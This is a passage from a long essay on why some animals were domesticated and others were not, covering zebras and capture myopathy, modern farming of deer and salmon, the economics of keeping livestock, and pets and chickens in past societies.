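An animal with capture myopathy may lose its coordination or become paralysed, and fear and distress raise the risk even apart from physical effort. In *The evolution of capture myopathy in hooved mammals* (2015), Blumstein, Buckner and colleagues collected the records that the later study used, and found the condition more often in species that run fast, live long, have large brains and never live in very small groups. Group living is supposed to make an animal easier to domesticate, but it may also come with a higher risk of capture myopathy.

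Blumstein and colleagues modelled the likelihood that someone had reported capture myopathy. Wildlife managers chase, net and dart wild animals, and vets write up the ones that die, but people rarely chase dairy cows to exhaustion. Domestic species may therefore have fewer reports partly because people already handle them gently. In that case, some of the association runs from domestication to capture myopathy, not the other way round. The method of capture matters too. According to *Conserving wildlife in a changing world*, a 2019 review of the condition, capture can involve a much longer chase than most predators would attempt, and more sources of stress. An early herder who took newborn foals from their mothers could have avoided the chase.

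The finding matters most for zebras. People domesticated the horse and the African wild ass but none of the three zebra species, and Steklis and colleagues think capture myopathy explains the difference better than social life does. Among living members of the horse family, only zebras suffer from it. *Nay to Prey*, a 2025 paper on horse behaviour, repeats this finding. Steklis and colleagues attribute it to horses losing most of their large predators at the end of the last ice age, while zebras still lived with lions, hyenas and wild dogs and kept the extreme reactions that helped them escape.

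To test this, they divided the horse family's range into six regions. For each region, they compared the share of the family's predators that had disappeared with the number of species in the family that suffer from capture myopathy. The correlation was −0.97, which looks very strong.

| Region | Predators lost | Species with capture myopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | 100% | 0 |
| Arabia and Iran | 83% | 0 |
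| North Africa | 82% | 0 |
| Europe | 80% | 0 |
| East Africa | 20% | 2 |
| South Africa | 0% | 2 |

There are only six data points, though. All the species with the condition are zebras, and all the zebras live in the two African regions that kept their predators, so the correlation amounts to a single comparison between zebras and everything else. Anything else that distinguishes eastern and southern Africa from other regions would correlate about as well. The African wild ass also lived in East Africa, where lions hunted it, yet it became the donkey.

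The evidence on horses has gaps as well. Przewalski's horse, from Mongolia, is the closest living animal to a wild horse. In one Hungarian park, vets attributed 0.81 percent of deaths among these horses to a heart condition, which was probably one animal. But people seldom chase horses in a park, so few would die this way however vulnerable they were. People also hunted wild horses heavily enough to reduce the herds severely. Palaeolithic hunters in France drove them into a dead end in the rock and speared them, and horse bones turn up at nearly half of 21 sites of that period in Russia.

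The zebra's record with people is better than its reputation. Settlers in southern Africa had good reason to want zebras, which carry the African horse sickness virus without falling ill. Midges spread the virus, and one epidemic in the 1850s killed about 70,000 horses in the Cape Colony, around two-fifths of the total. In the 1890s a coach company in the Transvaal trained teams of zebras, and in London the banker and zoologist Walter Rothschild drove a zebra-drawn carriage. The Scottish zoologist James Cossar Ewart crossed a zebra stallion with horse and pony mares, and a South African farming journal was still discussing the use of zebras and their hybrids in 1911.

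None of this lasted. Diamond blames the animal's temper. He says zebras become dangerous as they grow older, tend to bite and not let go, and are almost impossible to lasso because they watch the rope and duck. But transport operators also had good substitutes. Mules resist horse sickness better than horses do and were already trained for the work, and railways and motor vehicles soon took over. The hybrids were sterile, so they could not start a new breed. Most important, nobody bred zebras for tameness over many generations. The people who harnessed them showed that an adult zebra is hard to tame, but an adult aurochs probably would have been too.

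### Could selection have changed the zebra?

In an August 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued against Diamond that breeding can change a species greatly. Farmers took thousands of years to breed modern maize from plants with tiny cobs, and wolves were bred into poodles. Caplan suspected that a few hundred years of breeding would have changed zebras amazingly too. He also suspected Diamond of hindsight bias. If Inca cavalry had arrived in Europe on llamas in 1492, he thought, Inca historians would later have called the horse a hopeless candidate for domestication.

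An experiment on foxes gives some idea of how long domestication might take. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with about 130 silver foxes from fur farms and, with his colleague Lyudmila Trut, bred only the calmest, which his staff identified by putting a hand into each fox's cage. By the tenth generation about 18 percent of the pups sought human contact, whimpering and licking people as dogs do, and by the twentieth about 35 percent did. Foxes breed at a year old, so ten generations took little more than a decade.

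Zebras would take far longer. A mare has her first foal at about three or four, so a generation lasts perhaps six years, and ten generations would take about 60. Selection would also be weaker. Vixens have four or five pups at a time, which let Belyaev reject more than four out of five females. A zebra mare has only one foal at a time, and a breeder who kept one filly in five would need every mare to raise five daughters just to maintain the herd. The breeder could be much choosier about stallions, since one can serve many mares. On these assumptions, Caplan's estimate of a few hundred years looks reasonable, and perhaps too long.

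The comparison with maize is less helpful, because a farmer who plants a poor variety still eats the harvest every year. A zebra breeder gets meat while he waits, but only if he can pen the herd from the beginning, and whether he can is in dispute. The foxes also had a head start. In 2020 a group of biologists that included Larson pointed out that Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding since the 1890s. The foxes already reproduced in cages, and some of the traits that Belyaev's team credited to selection for tameness, such as patches of white fur, had appeared before the experiment began. Selection can reduce fear quickly, but only in a population that already lives and breeds in captivity.

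Caplan concedes that no modern investor would pay for generations of zebra breeding, especially when horses are available. A commenter on his post pointed out that this weakens Diamond's argument too. Diamond says Eurasian farmers ignored some wild barleys because they already had a domestic one, but he doesn't make the same allowance for colonists who gave up on zebras. The modern failures to domesticate zebras may therefore show only that the animal wasn't worth the trouble to people who owned horses and mules.

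The objection can't settle why Africans didn't domesticate zebras before livestock reached them from the north. Judging by horses, donkeys and camels, people domesticate transport animals only after long experience with other livestock. Africans south of the Sahara gained that experience with cattle, and by then cattle could do much of the work. In southern Africa, Khoekhoe herders trained oxen to carry loads and riders.

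### Attempts since 1800

Diamond lists six large mammals that modern breeders made organised efforts to domesticate: the eland, elk, moose, musk ox, zebra and American bison. He judges that these efforts had only very limited success. The record looks different if it also includes red deer, which are close relatives of the elk, and animals that his size and diet rules exclude.

| Animal | Start | Scale reached | Who paid |
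|---|---|---|---|
| Eland, Ukraine | 1890s | One research herd | Mainly the state |
| Moose, Russia | 1949 | A few dozen on the best-known farm | The state and a sanatorium |
| Musk ox, North America | 1954 | Under 100 on the main farm | Donors, visitors, buyers of knitwear |
| Red deer, New Zealand | 1969 | About 1.7 million at the peak | Buyers of venison and antler |
| Silver fox, Canada and Russia | 1890s | Millions on fur farms | Buyers of fur |
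| Atlantic salmon, Norway | About 1970 | Over a million tonnes a year | Buyers of food |

The eland seemed well suited to meat and dairy farming because it weighs as much as a cow or more, tolerates drought and gives very rich milk. The landowner Friedrich Falz-Fein brought some to his estate at Askaniya-Nova in southern Ukraine in the 1890s, and staff there began milking their descendants in 1948. Ranchers in southern Africa also tried eland. The animals bred readily and grew tame, so none of Diamond's obstacles stopped the work outright. But an eland can easily clear an ordinary cattle fence and gives far less milk than a dairy cow, and ranchers already had cattle.

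The moose's diet has limited attempts to farm it. Soviet researchers started a moose farm in 1949 in the Pechora-Ilych nature reserve in the northern Urals, and a second opened near Kostroma in 1963. The moose wander in the forest, and the cows come back to be milked. Each animal eats so much twig and bark that a large herd would soon strip the trees within reach, and hauling in branches takes labour. The Kostroma farm has supplied milk to a nearby sanatorium for decades, but it has never grown much.

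The anthropologist John Teal started the musk ox project to give Arctic villages an income from qiviut, the animal's soft underwool, which is warmer and finer than sheep's wool. He caught his first calves in northern Canada in 1954, raised them in Vermont, and moved the work to Alaska in the 1960s with about 30 animals from Nunivak Island. Musk oxen breed on the farm and let handlers comb out the qiviut by hand, though the bulls are dangerous in the mating season. Each adult gives two or three kilograms a year, and a cooperative of Alaska Native knitters has sold qiviut garments since 1969. The trade has lasted more than half a century but is still about the size of a craft business.

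New Zealand's deer farmers came closest to repeating what the first herders did. British settlers released red deer there in the nineteenth century for sport, and the deer multiplied until the government paid hunters to kill them. By the 1960s hunters were shooting them from helicopters and exporting the venison. Wild deer then became scarce, and the government legalised deer farming in 1969. Farmers caught live animals with nets and tranquilliser darts, and many died of stress, the problem that Steklis and colleagues identified. Enough survived behind two-metre fences to found herds that bred well, and within about 35 years the country had about 1.7 million farmed deer. The number has since fallen by about half as prices dropped and dairy farming paid better. This roughly matches the prey route, in which scarcity pushes hunters into herding, though New Zealand's farmers had steel wire and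 aircraft.

Red deer are nervous animals that bolt and jump, so Diamond's theory would have ruled them out for an early herder. People now farm them, which suggests that whether panic prevents herding depends partly on the herder's technology. American bison are a less dramatic example. Ranchers in the United States now keep nearly 200,000 of them behind strong fences and sell the meat for more than beef.

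Fur farming first paid for the Russian foxes, and Belyaev's institute kept the tame strain for research after that commercial purpose had ended. When state funding collapsed in the 1990s, the institute had to cut the breeding population from about 700 to about 100, and it began selling some tame foxes as pets. Laboratories also bred hamsters before families did. Larson and Fuller trace all the world's pet hamsters to one pair of siblings that a zoologist took from the Syrian desert in 1930.

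Most of the new domesticated species live in water. In 2007 the marine ecologist Carlos Duarte and his colleagues counted about 430 aquatic species, including seaweeds and shellfish, that people had domesticated since 1900. Their standard was lower than for livestock, since many of the species had been in captivity for only a few generations. Atlantic salmon, however, have changed a lot. Norwegian scientists collected eggs from about 40 rivers in the early 1970s and bred the fastest-growing fish. After about ten generations, farmed salmon grow at least twice as fast as wild ones in the same tanks. Salmon were worth farming even though they eat other fish, which is an obstacle under Diamond's argument about diet. Fish spend no energy on keeping warm and convert feed into flesh far more efficiently than a lion or even a cow, and salmon sold for enough to cover the remaining cost of feed.

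### Which attempts had a paying market

The attempts that grew large, with red deer, foxes and salmon, all had many paying customers. Eland, moose and musk oxen depended mostly on governments, donors or a few buyers of an unusual product. The zebra had a market for a few years, until its competitors improved. This fits the idea that people keep an animal when its return exceeds its upkeep and no substitute does the job more cheaply.

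It doesn't show that demand was the cause, because cost and demand are hard to separate. An animal that is easy to farm can be sold cheaply, which attracts customers. If moose had lived on hay, moose milk might have had a market too. Cases are cleaner when buyers already paid high prices for the wild animal before anyone could breed it.

Bluefin tuna and eels are cases of this kind. Researchers at Kindai University in Japan began trying to breed bluefin in 1970, when it was already a valuable fish. They did not raise fish from the eggs of captive-bred parents until 2002, and most bluefin on farms are still wild fish that farmers fatten in cages. Eels are even harder to breed. Japanese scientists bred a second generation in the laboratory in 2010, but the larvae drift in the open ocean for months and are extremely difficult to feed, so farms still stock their ponds almost entirely with young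 eels caught at sea. People in Japan eat tens of thousands of tonnes of eel a year, but the eel has not yet been domesticated.

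## Usefulness and the cost of keeping an animal

The first scientists to write on domestication thought people would never domesticate an animal they could breed but had no use for, which is the reverse of the eel's case.

### The usefulness condition

In 1868 Darwin gave three conditions for domestication. An animal generally had to be social, so that it would accept a person as head of its herd or family. It had to stay almost fully fertile in captivity. It had to be useful to people, or, at least in early times, it would not have been worth the labour. He thought these conditions were why the number of domesticated animals had never been large.

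Francis Galton had drawn up a longer list of eight conditions a few years earlier in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1863), a paper for the Ethnological Society in London. He cut them to six in the version published in 1865, and repeated those six in the chapter *Domestication of Animals* of his 1883 book, *Inquiries into Human Faculty*. The animals had to be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, breed freely, be easy to tend and "be found useful to the savages". By "savages" he meant the hunting peoples who, in his view, had domesticated nearly every species.

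Galton thought domestication began with hunters bringing home young animals for amusement, a practice travellers had seen all over the world. Usefulness mattered once the animal grew up and lost its charm. His example was a young seal that a Shetland fisherman caught and tamed. It lived around the hut and caught its own fish, but as it grew it pushed the children about and snapped at strangers. The family could not bear to kill it, so the fisherman dropped it in a stormy sea far from home. It returned within a day or two, and a visiting sportsman later shot it. Galton wrote that if the seal had been useful and less of a nuisance, the fisherman would have caught others and might have ended up with a domestic breed.

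Galton also saw that a useful animal could be too hard to keep. At King George's Sound in south-western Australia, people took dogs from the den as puppies and hunted lizards and bandicoots with them. In some seasons they had so little food that a dog had to leave its master and fend for itself for a few days. He thought such people would find maintaining a breed too much trouble.

Francis Galton had a broad idea of use. When he travelled in Damaraland, in what is now Namibia, around 1850, the chiefs valued their cattle far more for their stateliness and colour than for beef, and would hardly sell him an ox. He concluded that chiefs probably took pleasure in owning animals before they had any plan to eat them. A chief could also make other people look after his herd, so he could enjoy it without doing the work of keeping it.

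Later lists dropped the condition. Steklis and colleagues compared six lists, and only Darwin's and Galton's mention usefulness. It is missing from those by Diamond, Zeder, and the animal scientists E. B. Hale and Edward Price. One likely reason is that these writers were listing traits of animals. A gazelle's usefulness, unlike its growth rate, depends on who is keeping it and what else they have. Leaving usefulness out makes a list simpler but hides the possibility that people passed over a manageable animal because they already had a better one.

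### Reed's argument

The zoologist Charles Reed worked on excavations of early farming villages in Iraq. In an article for the Penn Museum, he argued that people could probably have domesticated most birds and all social mammals if they had made the effort. He thought economics and habit determined which ones they did domesticate.

Reed argues partly that wild animals are less wild than people suppose. The young sheep, goats and gazelles he had handled were docile from birth and stayed docile if people fed and treated them well. In Murchison Falls Park in Uganda, several old male African buffalo moved into the rangers' yards because the cut grass there was better. Boys rode them, and housewives chased them from the front doors with brooms. Diamond uses the same species as his most striking example of a dangerous temper. But a few old bulls that chose to live near houses are very different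 from a penned herd of cows with calves, and Reed's examples mostly concern taming rather than domestication.

The economic part of his case is stronger. Reed thought that keeping animals under prehistoric conditions must have wasted energy at first, and that hunting was often easier. People had no reason to pen and feed whales they could harpoon, or the moas of New Zealand and the elephant birds of Madagascar, which were giant flightless birds, now extinct. Prehistoric rock drawings show giraffes with ropes around their necks, and Reed suspected that people had tamed them and found them not worth the labour. Once one species had met a need, people had little reason to domesticate another. Reed asked why a society that already had sheep, goats, pigs and cattle would domesticate gazelles. He added that newly tamed gazelles stay "spooky" and are a bother to have around the house, which concedes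 something to Diamond.

Reed's best evidence may be the animals that have almost no fear of people, such as sea otters, manatees and the birds of Antarctica. Panic and bad temper cannot explain why nobody domesticated them. Economics might, though not quite in the way Reed describes. An animal that lets people walk up to it is easier to keep but also easier to hunt, and Reed notes that many visitors simply knocked the birds on the head.

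Reed's account can be criticized as circular just as easily as Diamond's, unless there is some independent way to judge whether an animal was worth keeping.

### When keeping an animal pays

Let R be the return from keeping a group of animals for a year and U the upkeep. Let H be what the keeper would gain by leaving the animals wild and hunting them, after allowing for the effort. Let S be what the keeper would gain by giving the same feed to the best substitute, after that animal's upkeep. Keeping the animals pays when both of these hold:

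R − U > H

R − U > S

The invented numbers below illustrate the conditions for a household that has grazing for one small herd. All amounts are in kilograms of meat a year, with labour counted as the plant food the household could have gathered in the same hours. The last column shows the amounts if somebody found a way to pen gazelles with much less labour.

| | Goats | Gazelles | Gazelles, cheaper pen |
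|---|---|---|---|
| Return (R) | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Upkeep (U) | 80 | 130 | 40 |
| Return minus upkeep | 120 | 20 | 110 |
| Gain from hunting (H) | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from substitute (S) | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Worth keeping? | Yes | No | No |

Gazelles yield less than goats because some die against the fence, and their upkeep is higher because they are harder to hold. With ordinary pens they fail both tests by a wide margin, so Diamond's explanation is enough. With the cheaper pen, gazelles are worth more kept alive than hunted, so a people without goats should start herding gazelles. A people with goats should not, because the same grass yields 120 kilograms from goats but only 110 from gazelles. In that case Reed's explanation is the right one, and finding it requires studying goats as well as gazelles.

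The gain from hunting can also change. If hunters killed so many gazelles that hunting brought in only 10 kilograms, even the badly penned herd would be a better choice than hunting, though still a worse one than goats. Scarcity of game therefore favours keeping animals in general, as it did with New Zealand's deer, but it doesn't favour keeping every species.

These figures are for an established herd, and the first years are worse. Suppose the household catches the local wild goats and spends four years building up a herd without eating any of them. Each year it uses 40 kilograms on upkeep and loses the 90 kilograms it used to get by hunting the goats, so after four years it is 520 kilograms worse off. An established herd brings in 30 kilograms a year more than hunting did, so the household needs a little over 17 more years to make up the loss. This is what Reed meant by wasted energy,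 and it suggests that few people would have started herding if they had carefully compared it with hunting.

### Milk, wool and traction

A goat raised for meat gives a return only once, when it is killed. Once it is fully grown, feeding it any longer is a loss, so the keeper does best to kill most of the males young and keep only enough females to replace the animals killed. Living animals can provide milk, wool and work year after year, which raises the return from the same number of animals.

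Suppose the herd includes 15 female goats, and each gives 20 kilograms of milk a year beyond what her kid drinks, a poor yield by modern standards. The 300 kilograms of milk contain roughly as much food energy as 140 kilograms of meat. If milking adds 40 kilograms to the upkeep, the herd's return minus upkeep rises from 120 to 220 kilograms. The household would then recover what it put into starting the herd in 4 years instead of 17. Milk also makes it harder for other animals to compete for the feed, since a gazelle herd would now have to return more than 220 kilograms after upkeep.

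Galton thought people would have found out about milk early, because goats seek out children to suckle them. In southern Africa, small children who could barely crawl took milk from his goats. In 1981 the archaeologist Andrew Sherratt argued that people began to use milk, wool and animal power on a large scale only in the fourth millennium BC, thousands of years after they first herded animals for meat. The use of milk turned out to be older than he thought, as traces of milk fat in pottery show that people in north-western Anatolia were using it by the seventh millennium BC.

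Wild sheep have a hairy coat over a short woolly layer that they shed each year, so fleeces came late and herders could not have started keeping sheep for them. Once sheep had fleeces, their owners may have bred them more carefully. Gillis and colleagues describe a study of sheep and goat teeth from the north-western Mediterranean that found stronger selection on sheep than on goats for some 8,000 years. The study's researchers suggest this is because sheep give meat, milk and wool. Goats also give meat and milk, so wool would have to account for much of the difference, at least in later periods.

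Cattle also work. A pair of oxen lets a household plough much more land than it could dig by hand, so part of what the household gets from them is grain. The oxen eat all year but plough for only a few weeks, which makes them hard to justify for a household with little land. Cattle manure also fertilises fields. Gillis and colleagues mention the Trypillia communities of the eastern European forest-steppe, who relied on it to grow cereals and pulses in the Copper Age.

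Slow growth, one of Diamond's obstacles to domestication, is a serious drawback in an animal that people eat as soon as it is grown, but a smaller one in an animal that then works for 15 years. This may help explain why people domesticated horses and camels, which mature more slowly than sheep or pigs.

### Whether people foresaw the use

"People domesticated animals because they were useful" can mean that people foresaw how the animals would be useful, that the benefits of keeping them outweighed the burdens from the start, or that they eventually did. Each claim needs different evidence.

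Galton could not believe that domestication came from "a preconceived intention, followed by elaborate trials", and credited a vast number of half-unconscious attempts instead. Darwin described a similar kind of selection, in which people keep their best animals and destroy the worst without any thought of altering the breed. Many archaeologists moved away from this view in the later twentieth century, but Spengler and colleagues, in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, report that since about 2009 opinion has been moving back towards slow and largely unconscious domestication. They think many archaeologists still find it hard to accept that people did not invent their crops.

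Galton had seen how this could work with cattle. When herders in southern Africa needed to slaughter an animal, they chose one that strayed or caused trouble, so the tame ones that led the herd home lived longer and left more calves. Lueck and Torrens's *Property Rights and Domestication* (2019) turns the same idea into an economic model. A group of hunters learns to confine some of the wild animals it used to hunt. Docile animals cost nothing to confine and aggressive ones do, so the group kills the aggressive ones first, without any aim of creating a domestic breed.

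In Lueck and Torrens's example, the group confines 200 animals, of which 99 percent are aggressive, and kills 50 in each period. The 150 survivors then breed back up to 200. As long as the group kills only aggressive animals, the number of docile ones grows by a third each period. It starts at 2 and reaches only about 20 after eight periods, but after 16 the whole herd is docile. Domestication therefore looks slow at first and then sudden. Lueck and Torrens suggest that if a period is a human generation of 30 years, the process takes 480 years. But herders slaughter animals every year, and with one-year periods the same arithmetic gives 16 years, so we can't use the model to work out how long domestication took. The model also assumes that docile parents have only docile young, which makes selection much faster than it would be in a real herd.

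Bones support the idea that people managed animals before the animals changed. Lueck and Torrens cite work by Zeder showing that people in the Near East began killing goats as herders do, taking young males and sparing females, about 10,900 years ago. Visible changes in the goats' bodies appear about a thousand years later. A herder who spared a female to have a kid the next spring had a use in mind, but nothing suggests that she was planning for a different kind of goat.

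The unconscious view may go too far if it leaves out that sort of planning. Charles Clement, who works on domestication in Amazonia, replies in *Exploring the Semantic Bog of Definitions of Domestication* that intentional and unintentional actions both contribute, and that universal definitions obscure what people chose to do. Spengler and colleagues accept that the case for a long, slow process is strongest for early cereals and much weaker for some other crops. Foresight may also explain how people who already kept livestock domesticated some later animals, such as horses and donkeys, but it probably doesn't explain the first domestications.

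### Whether the animals paid from the start

In Lueck and Torrens's model, hunting and confinement each yield 50 animals per period, so confinement is worthwhile in the first period only if holding 148 aggressive survivors costs less than the hunting it replaces. By the last period, confinement costs nothing. A group that compared the two methods only at the beginning might well have kept hunting, even though its descendants would have been better off with a herd.

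The archaeologist Brian Hesse doubted that the first herds produced more than hunting did. In *Animal Domestication and Oscillating Climates* (1982), he pointed out that many modern herders try to have as many animals as possible and avoid slaughtering them. They also protect their stock from predators, so their herds can contain more full-grown animals than wild ones do, and more of the grass goes to keeping adults alive instead of feeding growing animals. Such a herd may produce less meat than a wild population on the same land.

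On Hesse's account, the herder gains insurance. Suppose hunting brings in 110 kilograms of meat in a good year and 30 in a bad one, and one year in four is bad. The average is 90, so a herd that reliably gave 80 would be worse on average and would fail the condition R − U > H. But if the household needs 60 kilograms to get through a year, it would go hungry one year in four if it relied on hunting, and never if it relied on the herd. The condition can work only if the return includes security as well as meat.

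Real herds aren't that reliable. A drought that drives away game can kill livestock too, and Hesse says herders trade the hunter's gamble for worries about disease, predators and losses of stock. Their advantage is that they can decide when to slaughter. He expected this to matter most in dry regions with few kinds of game, where people had learned that bad spells were short and so had reason to wait them out.

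His main evidence comes from Ganj Dareh, a village site about 10,000 years old in the Zagros Mountains of western Iran. In the lowest layer, the goats killed were mostly kids and grown females, as one would expect if hunters were raiding wild nursery herds for part of the year. The layers above contain mud-brick houses, and some of the bricks carry what look like goat footprints. The ages and sexes of the slaughtered goats there fit a managed herd. The pattern for sheep did not change. So the hunters' descendants or successors became herders in the same place, which counts against Reed's belief that domestication could never have grown out of hunting. The evidence doesn't show whether the first herders ate better than the last hunters, so the argument about insurance remains a plausible reading of the bones.

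Other animals came to live near people without any such calculation. If cats came to granaries for the mice, keeping them took almost no food or work, and almost any benefit would have justified it. Chickens lived near people for centuries before anyone regularly ate them. For this reason, Spengler and colleagues object to any definition of domestication that requires a benefit to humans. Under such a definition, a population of scavenging dogs would become domestic on the day somebody noticed they were useful, even though the dogs had not changed. The claim that animals were worth their upkeep from the start is therefore true of some species, unproven for sheep and goats, and probably false for chickens.

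### Whether the animals paid eventually

Nearly every animal that people now breed in large numbers has at some point been useful enough to justify the food and work of keeping it. This could be true even if people didn't set out to domesticate it. Chance, curiosity or hunger could have brought many species into camps and villages, and people would have gone on feeding the ones that were useful enough. The rest would have left, died out in captivity or been eaten. On this view, usefulness explains why some relationships lasted, but not why they began.

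There are records of a few animals that people tamed and later stopped keeping. Galton and Reed both report that people in Sweden once used tame elk, called moose in America, to pull sledges or carry the post. The practice had stopped long before Galton's time. The giraffes in the rock drawings are another example, if they were tame. But the record is biased, because a species that people kept for a generation and then abandoned leaves few bones and no descendants. We know far more about the animals that were worth keeping than about those that weren't, so it is hard to say how often people kept a useless animal for a long time.

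### Necessary or sufficient

Usefulness is not enough for an animal to be bred on a large scale. Work elephants, eels and the hunting dogs of King George's Sound were all useful, but people either could not breed them in large numbers or lacked the resources to. People can also replace a useful animal with a substitute, even if the animal itself has not changed.

Usefulness, in the ordinary sense of supplying food, materials or labour, is not strictly necessary either. Animals that fed themselves did not need to be useful at first, and the Damara chiefs kept vast herds largely for display. But the condition is much stricter for large numbers of animals. A family can put up with one idle seal that catches its own fish, but ten thousand seals in pens would need somebody to bring them fish every day, and that person or their employer would want something in return. Some return that matters to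 whoever controls the feed is therefore close to necessary for large-scale breeding, and in most known cases it has been food, materials or work. How large the return has to be depends on the upkeep and on what else the keeper could do with the feed.

The comparison with substitutes also affects animals that nobody keeps. A wild gazelle needs no labour from a herder, but it eats grass that a goat could have eaten. Galton expected that as farming spread, the species that did not meet his conditions would gradually disappear as "useless consumers of cultivated produce". Sheep and goats now graze much of the land in Southwest Asia where gazelles used to live, although hunting also greatly reduced the wild herds.

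## Animals kept without being useful

People also feed animals that give them no food, materials or labour. If a stronger species keeps a weaker one only when the weaker one is useful, such animals should be rare, or people should soon give them up.

### Galton's catalogue

Galton questioned travellers and searched their books for wild animals that people had reared for pleasure, because he thought domestication had begun this way. In northern Canada the explorer Samuel Hearne knew of two tame moose that followed their owner's canoe along the riverbank and came to be petted when he landed. Hearne also watched people take wolf pups out of their dens, paint their faces with red ochre and put them back. In *Domestication of Animals* Galton added Polynesians who fed tame eels until they grew enormous, and Samoan chiefs who kept pigeons. When an American naval officer shot a chief's pigeon, the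 islanders thought it as bad as killing a man.

Some peoples fed animals for religious reasons. In the Niger delta, large sacred snakes moved freely about the villages. Kings kept animals for show. The explorer John Speke described a royal menagerie near Lake Victoria that had lasted for centuries but ended early in the reign of the king he met. The Aztec ruler Moctezuma's collection needed hundreds of keepers, by Hernán Cortés's account. Cortés burned the bird houses when he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521. Royal collections depended on a ruler who wanted them and could protect them.

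Galton concluded that people had repeatedly tamed every notable animal. Nearly all travellers had seen tame wild animals, though each had visited only a few camps, so he reckoned that people tried to tame animals thousands of times a year. He thought any species still wild must have lacked one of his conditions for domestication.

Some of the animals in the catalogue were caught for sale rather than for pleasure. One of Galton's correspondents thought that people on the West African island of Corisco let their children play with parrots and monkeys but caught the animals to sell to sailors. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace told Galton that Papuans caught great numbers of cockatoos and sold them readily, while Malays often refused to part with their pets.

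Rearing one fawn shows only whether people can tame that kind of deer. To find out whether they could domesticate it, somebody would have to raise a male and a female to adulthood, get them to mate, and keep the young. Whether pet-keepers ever got that far depends on what they did with pets that grew up.

### Pets in small-scale societies

Many hunting and gardening peoples already kept pets when outsiders first described their societies, so they did not copy the habit from the West. Longreads' *The Way We Treat Our Pets Is More Paleolithic Than Medieval* (2018) mentions Inuit who raised wolf cubs and the Cochimi of Baja California, who kept raccoons.

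One of the closest studies is *Growing, grown, gone* (2022) by the anthropologist Andrea Zuppi, who lived with the Madiha, a people of the Peruvian Amazon. Madiha hunters bring home the young of animals they have killed and give them to their wives, mothers or children. Nearly every house has tortoises and small parakeets. Women chew roasted banana and let the parakeets peck it from their mouths. A newly caught monkey is fed milk from a spoon and rides on its owner's head. The person who feeds it may also have to give up certain foods, such as tortoise meat, because the Madiha believe that the pet would otherwise die of worms. Owners do all this even though they will not eat their own pets.

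But the pets seldom last. Dogs and cats catch them, people step on them, and hungry neighbours sometimes steal and eat them on their first night in the village. If a pet does grow up, its owner usually loses interest and releases it or sells it to someone who will eat it. One man's grown parrot flew back to the roof of its old house every evening, but nobody fed it. When Zuppi got tired of cleaning up after a howler monkey and tried to give it away, the only people who wanted it were neighbours who meant to eat it. Some boys put it in a tree and shot it with arrows.

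Other Amazonian peoples treat grown pets in much the same way. The Paumari release theirs, and the Suruwaha kill and eat all of theirs except capuchin monkeys. *Village Ornaments*, a study of the Karitiana of Brazil, describes their constant wish to acquire more animals. But according to research that Zuppi cites, the Karitiana treat young pets lovingly and mostly mistreat adult ones.

Zuppi thinks the Madiha value the taming more than the animal. Adults give pets even to infants and remind children to watch over them. When a child's pet dies, they don't scold the child and often just find another one. Owning something that depends on you is part of becoming a full person there, so a pet has a kind of use in bringing up a child, until the animal is grown. That doesn't explain every case, though. One family joked about eating its large tortoise, but the tortoise was still alive when Zuppi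 came back more than two years later.

Aboriginal Australians had a similar relationship with the dingo. *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* (Serpell, 2021), a review of how wolves became dogs, reports that they caught dingo pups and cherished them but fed them poorly, and that most of the dogs wandered off as adults. Young dingoes were good company and warned of strangers, but adults ate a lot and stole food. People had no reason to breed dingoes because they could take another pup from a wild den, much as timber companies took elephants from the forest.

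These habits weaken Galton's inference. Suppose a camp rears two young animals of the same species, and each has one chance in ten of reaching adulthood. Both would survive in one case out of a hundred, and they would be of opposite sexes in half of those. If the owners then released or sold most adults, hardly any of Galton's thousands of attempts would have tested whether the species would breed. Over ten thousand years, even a tiny fraction might add up to many tests for monkeys and parrots, which people reared constantly, but to far fewer for large animals that people seldom brought home. Some species may have stayed wild because their keepers lost interest too soon, and not because of any defect in the animal.

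### Chickens

Chickens are the best-known case of an animal that people seem to have valued before they regularly ate it. Archaeologists used to date chicken bones much too early, because small bones easily sink into older layers of soil. For *Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe* (2022), Best, Doherty and colleagues radiocarbon-dated 23 supposedly early bones from 16 sites in Europe, Turkey and Morocco. Eighteen were younger than the layers they came from, including four from birds that had died since the 1950s.

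*The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens* (Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues, 2022) reassessed finds from more than 600 sites in 89 countries. The earliest certain chickens come from Ban Non Wat in Thailand, from about 1650 to 1250 BC. By about 1000 BC, people there were burying the birds in human graves.

Chickens reached Britain in the sixth or fifth century BC. Archaeologists often find the early ones as whole skeletons in their own graves, with no cut marks. A cockerel from Houghton Down in southern England was over two years old, and a hen from nearby Weston Down had broken her leg and lived long enough for it to heal, perhaps because somebody looked after her. Julius Caesar wrote that the Britons thought it wrong to eat hares, chickens and geese but raised them for pleasure. After the Roman conquest, people buried men with cockerels and women with hens, and worshippers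 at a temple in Gloucestershire sacrificed many cockerels to the god Mercury. Apart from a few very Roman places such as the palace at Fishbourne, people in Britain didn't eat chicken regularly until the third century AD. Best and colleagues put the delay between the birds' arrival and regular eating at 700 to 800 years. They found a similar delay in Italy and one of about 500 years in the Levant.

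The bones may exaggerate the pattern. A whole bird in a grave is much more likely to survive, and to interest an excavator, than the scattered bones of a bird that somebody ate. Some of the early birds may also have been useful for their eggs, which would leave no cut marks on the bones. The British chickens were already domesticated when they arrived, so they are evidence of how people treated an unfamiliar bird, not of why anyone first kept one. The evidence from Thailand is less clear. Many of the bones at Ban Non Wat come from young birds, as one might expect if people were eating them, and the graves there also contain pigs and cattle.

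Even so, the delay is hard to explain if people only wanted chickens for food. Best and colleagues think the first birds were prized as exotic. That would also explain why this value didn't last, since chickens breed quickly and an animal that anyone can own brings little prestige. Farmers now raise more than 70 billion chickens a year, mostly for meat, and typically kill them at about six weeks.

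### Cats

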